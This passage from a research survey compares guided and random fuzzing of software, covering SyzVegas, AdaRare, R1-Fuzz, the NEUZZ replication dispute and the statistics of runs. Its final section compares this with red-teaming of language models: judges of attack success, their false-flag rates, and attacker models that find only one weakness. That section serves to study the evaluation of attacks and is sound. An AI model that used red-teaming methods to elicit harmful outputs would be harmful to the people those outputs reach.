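where *c* is the number of new edges the task found, *t* is the time it took, and C and T are the total edges and total time so far. The ratio T/C is the average time the fuzzer has needed per edge. If it has found 100,000 edges in ten hours, an edge has cost 0.36 seconds on average. A task that finds five edges in one second then earns 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8, and a task that finds nothing in one second earns −1. A failed task that took only a tenth of a second loses just 0.1. The reward thus takes both the results and the loss of throughput into account, much as the break-even rule does.

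Mutation depends on triage for its seeds, so SyzVegas gives triage part of the reward when one of those seeds later leads to new coverage. It then scales all rewards to between −1 and 1. SyzVegas uses adversarial bandits, which do not require an option's reward to stay the same. A seed's chance of selection rises exponentially with its accumulated reward, and a seed that stops producing new coverage is soon selected less often.

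Wang and colleagues ran SyzVegas and default Syzkaller ten times each on Linux 5.6.13. After 24 hours, SyzVegas had a median of 38.7 percent more edge coverage, and its bookkeeping took about 2 percent of the time. Using a bandit only to choose seeds increased coverage by 23.2 percent. Using one to choose tasks helped early on, but the advantage was gone by the end of the day. In a separate seven-day experiment, the full system led by 15.0 percent.

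Across the seven-day runs, SyzVegas produced 24 types of crash and default Syzkaller produced 16. SyzVegas found an average of seven types per run, while the default found 5.7. Eleven types appeared only with SyzVegas, but nine of these appeared in just one run out of ten. Nine of the eleven also occurred in the kernel's code for text consoles, so several may come from the same fault.

Seven of the crashes were previously unknown. SyzVegas found six of them and the default fuzzer found four. Only two of the seven could be reproduced automatically. Both fuzzers found those two, but the default found them more often: it found one in six runs and the other in four, while SyzVegas found them in four runs and one run, respectively. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SyzVegas reaches more of the kernel in the same time, and modest evidence that it finds more bugs.

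The same idea helped less with ordinary programs. Wang and colleagues added their seed selection to EcoFuzz, an AFL-based fuzzer that already used a bandit, and ran the modified and original versions for 24 hours on 12 programs, including djpeg. The modified version's coverage was better on four programs, similar on six and worse on two. They say the benefit was small because most tests of such programs take about the same time, so accounting for time in the reward adds little.

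### Learning which settings to use

*AdaRare* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning algorithm to control the settings of AFL++, the successor to AFL. Every five seconds, the algorithm chooses one of five profiles, which determine settings such as how heavily AFL++ mutates its inputs and whether it prefers new seeds. The algorithm can instead choose an option called A6, which picks between the two profiles with the best recent results.

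AdaRare bases part of its reward on how many bytes match when the program compares two strings, so it can reward an input for getting closer to a match. This could help with checks like the 14-character password discussed earlier, where coverage shows no partial progress. AdaRare gets the compared values from CmpLog, an existing AFL++ feature that records them.

In the main experiment, with ten 24-hour runs per fuzzer on each program, AdaRare had higher median edge coverage than AFL++ on all eight programs. The gains ranged from 1.5 percent on the font library FreeType to 48 percent on the colour library lcms, and five of the eight were statistically significant. AFL++ did not have the same CmpLog set-up as AdaRare in this experiment. When Ma and colleagues gave AFL++ that set-up in a follow-up on five programs, AdaRare still led on all five by 0.5 to 26 percent, and four of these gains were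 statistically significant.

Another follow-up compares learning with chance more directly than the experiments above. Ma and colleagues switched off A6 and tested two otherwise identical versions, one that chose among the five profiles by learning and one that chose at random. The learning version reached 10 to 16 percent more edges on each of the five programs, and every difference was significant.

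However, random switching may be a weak baseline. In a separate set of runs, Ma and colleagues compared the learning version, again without A6, with one that did the same calculations but never applied the chosen profile. The learning version had higher coverage on four of the five programs, but none of the differences was significant. The learned choices of profile were clearly better than random ones, but the experiments don't establish that switching among these five profiles is better than leaving AFL++'s settings unchanged. Adding A6 improved the full system's results, by an amount that varied between programs.

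All of these comparisons count edges. AdaRare also found five memory-corruption flaws in embedded-device firmware, but no other fuzzer ran on it for comparison.

### Training a language model to write the inputs

The fuzzers in the two previous sections learn where to spend their effort but choose mutations mostly at random. Programs such as JavaScript engines, which run the code in web pages, reject most random mutations as invalid. A language model trained on a lot of JavaScript can write valid code far more often, but this alone does not make it a better fuzzer. When Eom and colleagues replaced AFL's mutations with those of existing language models, errors fell, but coverage sometimes fell too. Some models reached 12 to 16 percent less of V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, than random mutation did, and 4 to 13 percent less of JerryScript, a smaller engine. Eom and colleagues suspect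 that the models kept writing the most typical code for each context, while random mutation also produced unusual combinations.

Eom and colleagues' fuzzer, CovRL-Fuzz, blanks out parts of a JavaScript program and has a language model fill them in. It penalises the model for invalid code and rewards it for coverage, giving more weight to code that earlier tests rarely reached. As with the 1/k bonus, reaching familiar code earns little reward. After each cycle of mutations, reinforcement learning updates the model while keeping it close to its previous version. Combining validity and coverage fits the advice in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* to base the reward on what happens when the program runs and to add coverage where exploration matters. They report higher coverage and more bugs than earlier JavaScript fuzzers achieved. CovRL-Fuzz found 48 security-related bugs in the latest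 JavaScript engines, 39 of them previously unknown.

*R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) goes further by showing the model parts of the target's source code. The system picks a branch that an existing input did not take, extracts the functions that lead to it, and prompts the model for a new input that takes it. Rewarding only success would make rewards too sparse, so inputs that get close earn partial credit. For example, if the original input ran through four functions on its way to the branch, and the new input runs through the first three before turning off elsewhere, the new input earns 3/4. An input earns 1 if it reaches the branch but goes the same way as the original, and 2 if it takes the new way. Since the original input would itself earn 1, the system gives an exact copy only 0.1 to discourage copying.

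A fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on branches from ten programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters and the databases SQLite and DuckDB. Training raised its first-attempt success rate from about 9 to 51 percent on test questions from the same programs, all about branches that some existing input had already reached. During fuzzing, the questions concerned branches that no input had reached, and the success rate fell to between 0.8 and 23 percent, depending on the program. In 24 hours on PHP, the model answered 5,772 questions, about four a minute, and 473 of its inputs reached the intended branch. AFL++ ran alongside it and mutated the successful inputs at its usual speed.

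The baseline was AFL++ without a model. Each fuzzer ran for 24 hours per program, and coverage was averaged over five runs. The trained model raised coverage by nearly 40 percent on average, with gains of 2 percent on PHP and 128 percent on DuckDB. But much of this came from adding a language model, with or without the training, and the same model without it doubled coverage on DuckDB. Across the ten programs, the median gain from the training was only about 4 percent.

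The effect on bug counts was much larger. AFL++ found one previously unknown bug on its own, one with the untrained model, and 23 with the trained model. The paper's headline figure of 29 includes six that only other language models found. Much larger models without this training found up to 15. On PHP, where coverage had risen by only 2 percent, the trained model found six bugs and AFL++ alone found none. Coverage was evidently a poor guide to bug counts here, because it understated the difference between the fuzzers.

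This is the strongest result for reward in any of these studies, since the trained and untrained models differ only in the training. But the 24-hour budget doesn't include that training, in which the model wrote about a million inputs (1,000 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight answers per question). It then answered about 69,000 questions in one day of fuzzing on each of the ten programs. Lin and colleagues made sure that the fuzzing did not repeat training questions, but all ten programs had supplied some of those questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help on a program the model had never seen.

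### Finding bugs by reading the code

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a language model produced some of the inputs by reading source code rather than by search. In the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, the established fuzzers never reached a branch that handles one type conversion. Reaching it takes several coordinated steps, including defining two variables in different kinds of storage and assigning one to the other. The model wrote a suitable program using a comment in the source code that explains the rule. When Lin and colleagues deleted the comment, the model could still work out what to do from the function and variable names.

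Larger language models now do this kind of work as agents that can search a whole code base, run programs and follow up on what they find. By 2026, such agents were finding flaws in widely used software that fuzzers had tested for years. An agent can notice that a function never checks the length of its input and write a single test to confirm the flaw. A fuzzer would have to find that input among billions of others, whether it chose its tests at random or by reward. The agents' success is therefore evidence for the value of reading code, not for reward-driven search over inputs. Before release, reinforcement learning taught many of these models general skills such as programming, but it did not use scores from earlier tests of the program they were inspecting.

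## Do the gains survive independent tests, and do they grow with the target?

In nearly all the comparisons in the previous section, developers were testing their own fuzzers. When other researchers repeat comparisons like these, the gains tend to shrink, often because the original baseline was weak or badly configured. There is some evidence that guidance helps more on larger targets, but those targets also differ in many other ways, so size may not be the reason.

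### The dispute over NEUZZ

*NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) is a fuzzer that uses a neural network to decide which bytes of a file to change. AFL first runs on the target for an hour to collect inputs and the edges each one reached. The network then learns to predict the edges from the bytes. Its predictions change gradually, unlike a real program's abrupt jumps between branches, so NEUZZ can calculate how strongly each byte affects the predicted chance of reaching a chosen edge. It then mutates the bytes with the strongest effect.

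Suppose a program crashes only if 3^(a+b) lies between 1 and 2, where *a* and *b* are numbers in the input. Coverage shows which branch an input took, but not how close it came to taking another. A neural network trained on inputs from the branches on either side of that range predicts a gradual change between them, and the slope of that prediction shows which way to change *a* and *b*.

Dongdong She and colleagues tested NEUZZ against ten other fuzzers on ten programs. They reported that NEUZZ reached three times as much edge coverage in 24 hours and found 31 previously unknown bugs that the other fuzzers had missed.

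NEUZZ learns from earlier tests by correcting its predictions against recorded coverage, and it receives no reward for choosing a good test. Its results are therefore not evidence about reward-driven search, but the dispute over them shows how much a published advantage can depend on the experimental set-up.

*Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) compared six fuzzers on 23 programs, running each fuzzer on each program 30 times for 24 hours. AFL covered more than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, and more than PreFuzz, a successor to NEUZZ, on 18. The team also wrote its own version, Neuzz++, as an add-on to AFL++. Neuzz++ did better than both NEUZZ and PreFuzz on 21 programs, but it had the best coverage of all six fuzzers on only two, while AFL++ had the best on ten. On 16 of the programs, Neuzz++ added less than 0.5 percent to the edges that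 AFL++ reached.

Nicolae and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. First, the network's training data lists only edges that some input has already reached, so NEUZZ cannot target new ones and finds them mostly by luck. Second, the network learned very little. On the image library libpng, when it predicted that an unfamiliar input would reach an edge, it was right 28 percent of the time. Guessing would do about as well, because the average input reached 28.8 percent of the listed edges.

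NEUZZ's designers rejected these findings in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), alleging four faults in the re-evaluation. They say a missing line of code made NEUZZ restart the program for every test, while its rivals used persistent mode, which keeps the program in memory and can run tests 10 or 20 times as fast. A mistyped function name crashed the neural-network module, so NEUZZ stopped learning before its 24 hours were up. The 2023 team also trained the network on inputs descended from many seeds, although the designers had meant it to learn from small variations on a single seed. And the team counted the inputs from only one of the two folders where NEUZZ saves its results.

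After correcting these faults, She and colleagues ran NEUZZ and AFL five times each on four programs, and NEUZZ covered more code on all four. It also ran about as many tests per second as AFL (1,832 against 1,808 on the download tool curl, for example), which contradicts the 2023 team's view that fuzzers of this kind are far slower.

The gains were between 2 and 34 percent, much less than the threefold lead reported in 2018 on other programs. They are close to what AFL++ achieves without a neural network. In *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, Zhang, Malmain and colleagues compiled the results of nine experiments from 2021 on FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, which include results for AFL and AFL++ on the same four programs.

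| Program | NEUZZ's lead over AFL, corrected rerun | AFL++'s lead over AFL, FuzzBench |
|---|---|---|
| bloaty | 10% | 1% |
| curl | 2% | 2% |
| FreeType | 34% | 36% |
| libxml2 | 27% | 20% |

The comparison is rough because the two columns use different coverage measures and set-ups. But a lead over AFL is weak evidence that NEUZZ would beat AFL++, which She et al. did not run. Three of the four alleged faults concern only the modified copy of NEUZZ, so they don't explain why Neuzz++ did poorly. The objection about training data might explain it, because Neuzz++ also learns from a mixed collection of inputs.

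### A bandit in the same comparison

One of the six fuzzers in the 2023 experiment, Havoc-MAB, was reward-driven. It is a version of AFL that chooses mutations with a two-layer bandit instead of at random. It came second to AFL++ on coverage and had the best result on eight programs.

Havoc-MAB also produced a wider variety of crashes than AFL, with 1,375 distinct stack traces over all runs to AFL's 274. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when a program crashed, and Nicolae and colleagues treated crashes with different traces as different. Havoc-MAB had more distinct traces than AFL on nine of the 12 programs that crashed, and fewer on one. Nearly half of its total came from a single program, and one bug can leave many traces, so it didn't necessarily find five times as many bugs. But the result is evidence that a bandit improves AFL, and it comes from researchers who had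 no stake in Havoc-MAB and were sceptical of machine learning in fuzzing.

AFL++ produced 7,329 distinct traces, over five times as many as Havoc-MAB. In Havoc-MAB's original experiments, AFL++ had done worse than plain AFL. Nicolae and colleagues attribute this to those experiments' use of a slow mode that restarts the program for each test. When they turned off persistent mode, which runs many tests without restarting, on four programs, AFL++'s coverage fell by 56 to 84 percent, while most of the other fuzzers lost far less. The slow mode thus removed AFL++'s main advantage, its throughput, and made the learning fuzzers look better by comparison.

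### Repeating published experiments

These problems are common in fuzzing research. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They found that 20 percent left out at least one relevant competitor, and 3 percent did not compare the new fuzzer with the one it was built on. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly. In four of these, the new fuzzer had extra preparation time that wasn't counted, much as Lin and colleagues did not count the training of their language model in their 24 hours of fuzzing. Another paper gave every fuzzer the same number of tests instead of the same time, which leaves the time taken by slow guidance out of the comparison.

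Schloegel and colleagues then tried to reproduce results from eight papers, two of them about fuzzers that learn which seeds or mutations to use. In its original evaluation, EcoFuzz, the bandit-based fuzzer to which SyzVegas's designers had added their seed selection, found many program paths per test. Schloegel and colleagues instead measured branch coverage over time, on three programs where EcoFuzz had originally found the most paths. EcoFuzz covered fewer branches than AFL and its variant AFLFast, except on libpng, where it roughly matched AFLFast. EcoFuzz's designers replied that their goal was to find more paths in fewer tests, not more branches in less time. That goal is legitimate, but a tester with a fixed amount of machine time needs a fuzzer that covers more branches in that time.

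DARWIN uses an evolutionary algorithm to adjust how often it applies each type of mutation, keeping and varying the settings that work best. Its designers reported that it had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but when Schloegel and colleagues reproduced the experiment, it had the highest on 4 of 18. They also built a version that changed the settings at random and found no statistically significant difference between it and the original. In the equivalent test of AdaRare, learning clearly outperformed random switching, but AdaRare's own designers ran that test.

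Crash counts can also mislead. MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory, produced far more "unique crashes" than AFL by AFL's own definition, which depends on the edges a crashing input crosses. But when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, they found that MemLock had exposed three bugs and AFL four.

Even bugs with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for security flaws, need checking. The reviewers looked up 339 CVE numbers claimed in 35 of the papers. Developers had acknowledged 43 percent of the flaws. Another 26 percent were not yet public, and most of the rest were invalid or ignored.

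The eight reproductions don't show how often fuzzing results fail in general, because Schloegel and colleagues chose papers whose evaluations had already caught their attention. Their review of 150 papers is more representative because they drew the papers at random from 289.

### How many runs are enough?

In the same review, 63 percent of the papers used no statistical test, and 55 percent had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. With very few runs, even a test may be useless. The usual test, Mann-Whitney U, ranks the runs of two fuzzers together and checks whether one fuzzer's runs tend to rank higher. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the fuzzers, and in two of them one fuzzer has the top three ranks. This happens by chance 10 percent of the time, so three runs each can never meet the usual 5 percent threshold, however large the gap.

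Zhang and colleagues studied why fuzzing runs vary. Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation. AFL++ prioritizes inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay can change which input it picks next, after which the runs diverge. On the database SQLite, runs of the same fuzzer completed anywhere from 77 million to 1.6 billion tests in 23 hours.

Coverage varies less than throughput, but enough to change which fuzzer wins. The nine FuzzBench experiments compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs, usually with about 20 runs each. Libpng was the only program on which the ranking stayed the same in all nine. On curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May 2021 and lost to it four days later. In one case, the second-best fuzzer dropped to ninth.

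For a gain of *P*, Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of runs each fuzzer needs as

n ≈ 1.80 / [ Φ( P / (√2 · CV) ) − ½ ]²

Here CV is the standard deviation between runs divided by the mean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula allows a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 5 percent risk of missing a real gain. If coverage varies by 10 percent between runs, confirming a 10 percent gain takes about 27 runs, a 5 percent gain about 94, and a 2 percent gain about 570. In the FuzzBench data, 20 runs were enough to tell the two fuzzers apart in about 55 percent of pairs.

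Large gains can therefore be convincing after ten runs, as with SyzVegas's 38.7 percent on the Linux kernel, but small gains need more. Lin and colleagues measured a median coverage gain of about 4 percent from reward training their model, using five runs per program. On a program whose coverage varied by 5 percent between runs, confirming such a gain would take about 39 runs.

Zhang and colleagues don't expect anyone to run hundreds of trials, so they suggest using short pilot experiments to find the programs on which fuzzers differ most clearly. This would save machine time, but a benchmark of these programs would exaggerate how much fuzzers differ on other programs.

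### A bandit against AFL++'s default

*Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) is a useful check on the bandit approach because its baseline is strong. The paper's T-Scheduler replaces only AFL++'s method of choosing seeds.

T-Scheduler uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance exploration and exploitation. For each seed, it draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates, then picks the seed with the highest value. A seed with few tries has a wide range, so its value is sometimes very high and it gets another try. As the tries add up, the ranges narrow and T-Scheduler picks the best seed more often.

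T-Scheduler uses edges rather than seeds as the arms of its bandit. For each edge, it counts how many of the inputs that crossed it found something new and how many did not. It draws a value for every edge, adjusts the values to favour rarely crossed edges, and mutates a small, fast input that crosses the edge with the highest value. The method has no settings to tune.

Luo and colleagues tested three versions of T-Scheduler on Magma, a benchmark of programs with known bugs. Each fuzzer ran ten times per target, for 72 hours each time. The bug counts summed over all runs were 477 for the best version of T-Scheduler, 468 for each of the other two, and 472 for AFL++'s default.

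A lead of 1 percent for the best of three versions is small, and it depends on the choice of programs. On PHP, T-Scheduler scored 30 and the default 19, but on libpng it scored 18 and the default 29. Without PHP, the default would have led. However, T-Scheduler had the best result on four of the five measures of bug finding that Luo and colleagues used, including how quickly it found each bug.

The default method is a set of hand-written rules that already favour fast inputs and rarely tried seeds. These rules apparently capture most of what the bandit learns, with very little overhead. Learning can also add too much overhead. Luo and colleagues found that AFL-HIER, an earlier fuzzer that uses reinforcement learning to choose seeds, had more than twice the overhead of AFL++'s rules and achieved nothing more.

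### Program size and fuzzer rankings

Even among fuzzers that don't learn from reward, the ranking changes as programs get larger. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) tested AFL, AFL++, LibFuzzer and Entropic, which is based on LibFuzzer, on 11 programs. They ran each fuzzer 24 times per program, for 24 hours each time, and started each run from a different random sample of seeds. They then used regression to estimate how the properties of the programs and seeds affected each fuzzer's rank.

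AFL++ ranked higher on larger programs, while LibFuzzer ranked lower. From the smallest program to the largest, a difference of ten places in the list by size, AFL++'s rank improved by about one place out of four and LibFuzzer's worsened by about one. Entropic's rank hardly changed.

The seeds could matter even more. On the colour library lcms, an AFL run had an 85 percent chance of beating a LibFuzzer run when both started from seeds generated by LibFuzzer. When both started from AFL's seeds, the chance was below 1 percent. A fuzzer apparently gains most from seeds it would not have found on its own.

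All four fuzzers are coverage-guided, so Wolff and colleagues' results don't show whether learning helps more in large programs, but they do show that a fuzzer's lead can grow for other reasons. SyzVegas, for example, gained more on the Linux kernel than its seed-selection method did on 12 ordinary programs, but the baseline fuzzer, the seeds and the kind of target also differed between the two tests.

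### Random testing against five guided methods

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly comparing guided and random testing on targets of different sizes. Its targets are neural networks that control a simulated vehicle or robot, rather than ordinary programs. The "reinforcement learning" in the title refers to how these networks were trained, not to how the fuzzers search for their failures.

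In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth until it climbs out of a valley, and the fuzzer varies one number, the starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, and the fuzzer varies 15 numbers. CARLA is a realistic driving simulator where the fuzzer varies 63 numbers, such as the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A crash means the controller fails at its task: the car doesn't get out of the valley in time, the robot falls over, or the vehicle collides or doesn't arrive in time. To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable controller succeeded from the same start.

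They compared random testing with five guided methods:

- MDPFuzz favours starting points where a small change has a large effect on how well the controller does. It is guided fuzzing, not reinforcement learning.
- QDFuzz searches for failures that differ in behaviour as well as for more failures.
- G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to write test scenarios and rewards it for unfamiliar end states.
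- CureFuzz favours scenarios that a neural network finds hard to predict, as a measure of novelty.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if it begins to resemble previous ones.

Each method had five runs of 12 hours on each task. Random testing averaged 5,731 crashes on MountainCar, 8,026 on BipedalWalker and 157 on CARLA. The table compares the guided methods with these results. In each cell, the first number is the number of tests relative to random testing, the second is the relative hit rate, and the third is the resulting number of crashes. (Some products are slightly off because of rounding and averaging.)

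| Method | MountainCar (1 input) | BipedalWalker (15 inputs) | CARLA (63 inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 0.71 × 1.44 = 1.02 | 0.81 × 1.83 = 1.49 | 0.80 × 2.30 = 1.85 |
| QDFuzz | 0.72 × 1.32 = 0.95 | 0.30 × 3.07 = 0.91 | 0.92 × 1.36 = 1.24 |
| G-Model | 0.39 × 0.54 = 0.21 | 0.23 × 0.57 = 0.13 | 1.00 × 1.20 = 1.20 |
| CureFuzz | 0.14 × 1.33 = 0.18 | 0.20 × 0.63 = 0.12 | 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 |
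| SeqDivFuzz | 0.14 × 1.33 = 0.18 | 0.02 × 0.73 = 0.01 | 0.87 × 0.58 = 0.49 |

MDPFuzz's advantage over random testing grew from 2 percent to 49 and then 85 percent. No other method beat random testing on the two simpler tasks, but QDFuzz and G-Model both did on CARLA. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz tripled random testing's hit rate but ran only 30 percent as many tests, so it found fewer crashes, which illustrates the break-even rule.

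### Is size the reason?

Simulator speed explains part of this pattern. The larger target suited a method like G-Model better largely because it was slower, so guidance added relatively little to the time per test. Random testing took about 0.07 seconds per test on MountainCar, 0.1 on BipedalWalker and 18 on CARLA. G-Model ran less than half as many tests as random testing on the simpler tasks and just as many on CARLA.

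But MDPFuzz's hit rate relative to random testing also rose, from 1.44 to 1.83 to 2.30, which the simulator's speed cannot explain. G-Model's rose too, with nearly all of the increase on CARLA. The other three methods showed no steady improvement, and SeqDivFuzz's relative hit rate fell with each step up in size. So larger inputs may make some kinds of guidance more valuable, but evidently not guidance in general.

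Three tasks are also too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between them. From MountainCar to CARLA, the controller grew from about 134,000 parameters to 1.5 million, and the number of starting seeds fell from 10,000 to 100. Failures also became more common, occurring in about 1 percent of random tests on MountainCar, 2 percent on BipedalWalker and 7 percent on CARLA. None of the three tasks resembles a search for a failure that occurs once in a million tests.

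The CARLA results also varied greatly between runs. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 160. Its lead of 134 crashes is less than two standard errors, each about 72 crashes. Kang and colleagues found MDPFuzz significantly ahead of every other method, but they tested all three tasks together rather than CARLA alone. G-Model led by only 31 crashes on CARLA, but its runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 18. G-Model is the only method here that trains a generator on a reward, so its lead is the study's best evidence for reward-driven search, though it applies only to the slowest task.

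CureFuzz, whose novelty score resembles the exploration bonus of Borgarelli and colleagues, found fewer crashes than random testing on all three tasks. On CARLA the difference was well within the variation between runs. On the other two, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz stopped hours before the time limit because they discard seeds aggressively. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, exactly the number of starting seeds, which suggests that it discards each seed after one crash. Its low totals may therefore be due more to that rule than to its novelty score.

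### More crashes of fewer kinds

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if the starting seed or the path of the vehicle or robot differs at all, so two nearly identical falls count as two crashes. They therefore also clustered the crashes by behaviour and, separately, by input. On MountainCar, every method's crashes fell into two behaviour clusters. The other tasks showed larger differences.

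| Method | Behaviour clusters, BipedalWalker | Behaviour clusters, CARLA | Input clusters, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 15.8 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| QDFuzz | 16.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found 85 percent more crashes than random testing but only a third as many kinds of behaviour (2.0, the lowest score of any method in the study). Once it finds a weak spot, it apparently keeps producing variations of the same failure. G-Model found the most kinds of behaviour on CARLA but tied for the fewest on BipedalWalker. Random testing found more kinds than MDPFuzz on both tasks, and nearly as many as the best method on BipedalWalker.

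The number of crashes a method found was also a poor guide to how useful they were for repairs. Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker controller on each method's crashes, using the same amount of crash data each time, then tested every retrained controller with all six methods. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes in this experiment, but retraining on them reduced the number of crashes every method found by 2 to 80 percent. No other method's crashes reduced all six counts. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, random testing found 15 percent more crashes than before and MDPFuzz found 31 percent more.

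The methods rarely produced crashes from the same starting seeds. So a tester who wants many different failures would probably do better to split the time between random testing and one or more guided methods than to give it all to the method with the highest count.

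## How do failures, scores and rewards differ between software and language models?

Guided search has some advantages in red-teaming that it lacks in fuzzing. Each test is slow, so the time spent on guidance matters less, and unwanted answers are often common enough to be used as the reward. But the judge that assigns this reward makes mistakes, language models don't yet have an equivalent of code coverage, and the unguided baseline already produces sensible prompts. When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes are the most serious problem because they can easily outnumber the real failures.

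### What counts as a failure

Many fuzzers detect bugs with a sanitizer, a compiler tool that adds checks to a program and stops it when, for example, it writes to memory it shouldn't touch. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman used one on all 24 programs in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022). An input that sets off such a check will usually do so again, so a tester can confirm the failure by running the program on it again. The sanitizer needs no information about what the program is for, but it therefore misses faults that only produce a wrong result.

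Whether a model's answer counts as a failure depends on a policy about what the model should not write, and many researchers don't state theirs. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted an earlier definition or let the judge decide. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A program that searches for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, though a person might well decide that the answer couldn't harm anyone.

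To measure the effect of such choices, Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers from two small Llama models under one automated attack. The attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge. All eight judges passed 918 of the answers and flagged 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labelled harmful.

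The measured failure rate also depends on the threshold. When one judge rated harm from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more as a failure gave an attack success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. The choice of judge could also reverse a comparison between models. Two models were about equally vulnerable according to human labels, but one judge found more than twice as many failures in the older model, and another found more than twice as many in the newer one.

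A single retry can also miss a failure by chance. If a prompt elicits a harmful answer 10 percent of the time, a tester who retries it once has a 90 percent chance of seeing a harmless answer.

### Counting distinct failures

Böhme and colleagues' fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped reports that had the same type of crash and the same three functions at the top of the stack trace, which left 409 groups. Two engineers then merged these by hand into 235 bugs. The work was slow but had a clear aim, because two crashes are the same bug if one repair removes both.

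Red-teamers have no equivalent test, because nobody can repair one line of a language model and see which attacks stop working. Further training changes many behaviours at once. Researchers compare the prompts instead. Padmakumar and colleagues use a small model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate how similar the lists are on average. But two prompts may or may not exploit the same weakness, however similar they are on this measure. Only 11 of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review measured the diversity of attacks.

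This makes it easier to overrate a guided search that keeps finding the same weakness. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker model trained with a general safety judge could learn to elicit only profanity, even though the judge can detect many other problems.

### When most flags are false

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad, and a judge catches every bad answer but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 answers, it flags the 100 bad ones and 999 harmless ones. About 10 in 11 flags are false, even though the judge classifies about 99 percent of answers correctly.

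In general, if a share *p* of the answers is bad, and the judge flags a share *s* of the bad answers and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then

share of flags that are right = p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

A judge like this works well when failures are common. At the 3.7 percent rate of bad answers that Perez and colleagues measured for their chatbot, about 79 percent of the judge's flags would be right. If one answer in a million were bad, only about one flag in 10,000 would be right.

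The table applies the formula to measured error rates. The first four rows come from Wan and colleagues' 1,040 answers. The other two come from *SARSteer* (2025), which checked a judge on 500 answers from models that process audio, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), which checked one on 270 answers. The last column shows the result if each judge had the same error rates on a model that gave one harmful answer in 1,000.

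| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | False flags in the study | False flags at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 56% | 0.6% | 18% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 2.0% | 31% | 96% |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 85% | 2.7% | 40% | 97% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27% | 4.5% | 78% | 99% |
| Judge in *SARSteer* | 98% | 14% | 19% | 99% |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 87% | 13% | 6% | 99% |

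In the last judge's own study, 94 percent of its flags were right, but about 72 percent of the answers in the sample were harmful, which raises that figure. The study reports a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, calculated as a share of all 270 answers. As a share of the harmless answers alone, the rate is about 13 percent.

The final column may be too pessimistic. A model that rarely fails will mostly give plain refusals and ordinary answers, which should be easier to judge than the borderline cases in these samples. But some judges get even refusals wrong. OpenAI Moderation checks only the answer, not the request, and 32 of the answers it wrongly flagged from one model were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

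Other measurements of judges are more favourable. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges matched the majority vote of three people on 92.2 percent of 500 answers. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges and people gave a model's written reasoning the same 1-to-5 score 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for two people, though on only 80 examples. Judges can evidently be about as consistent as people on a mixed sample. But overall agreement is a poor measure of how well they find rare failures, because if one answer in 1,000 is bad, a judge that never flags anything is right 99.9 percent of the time.

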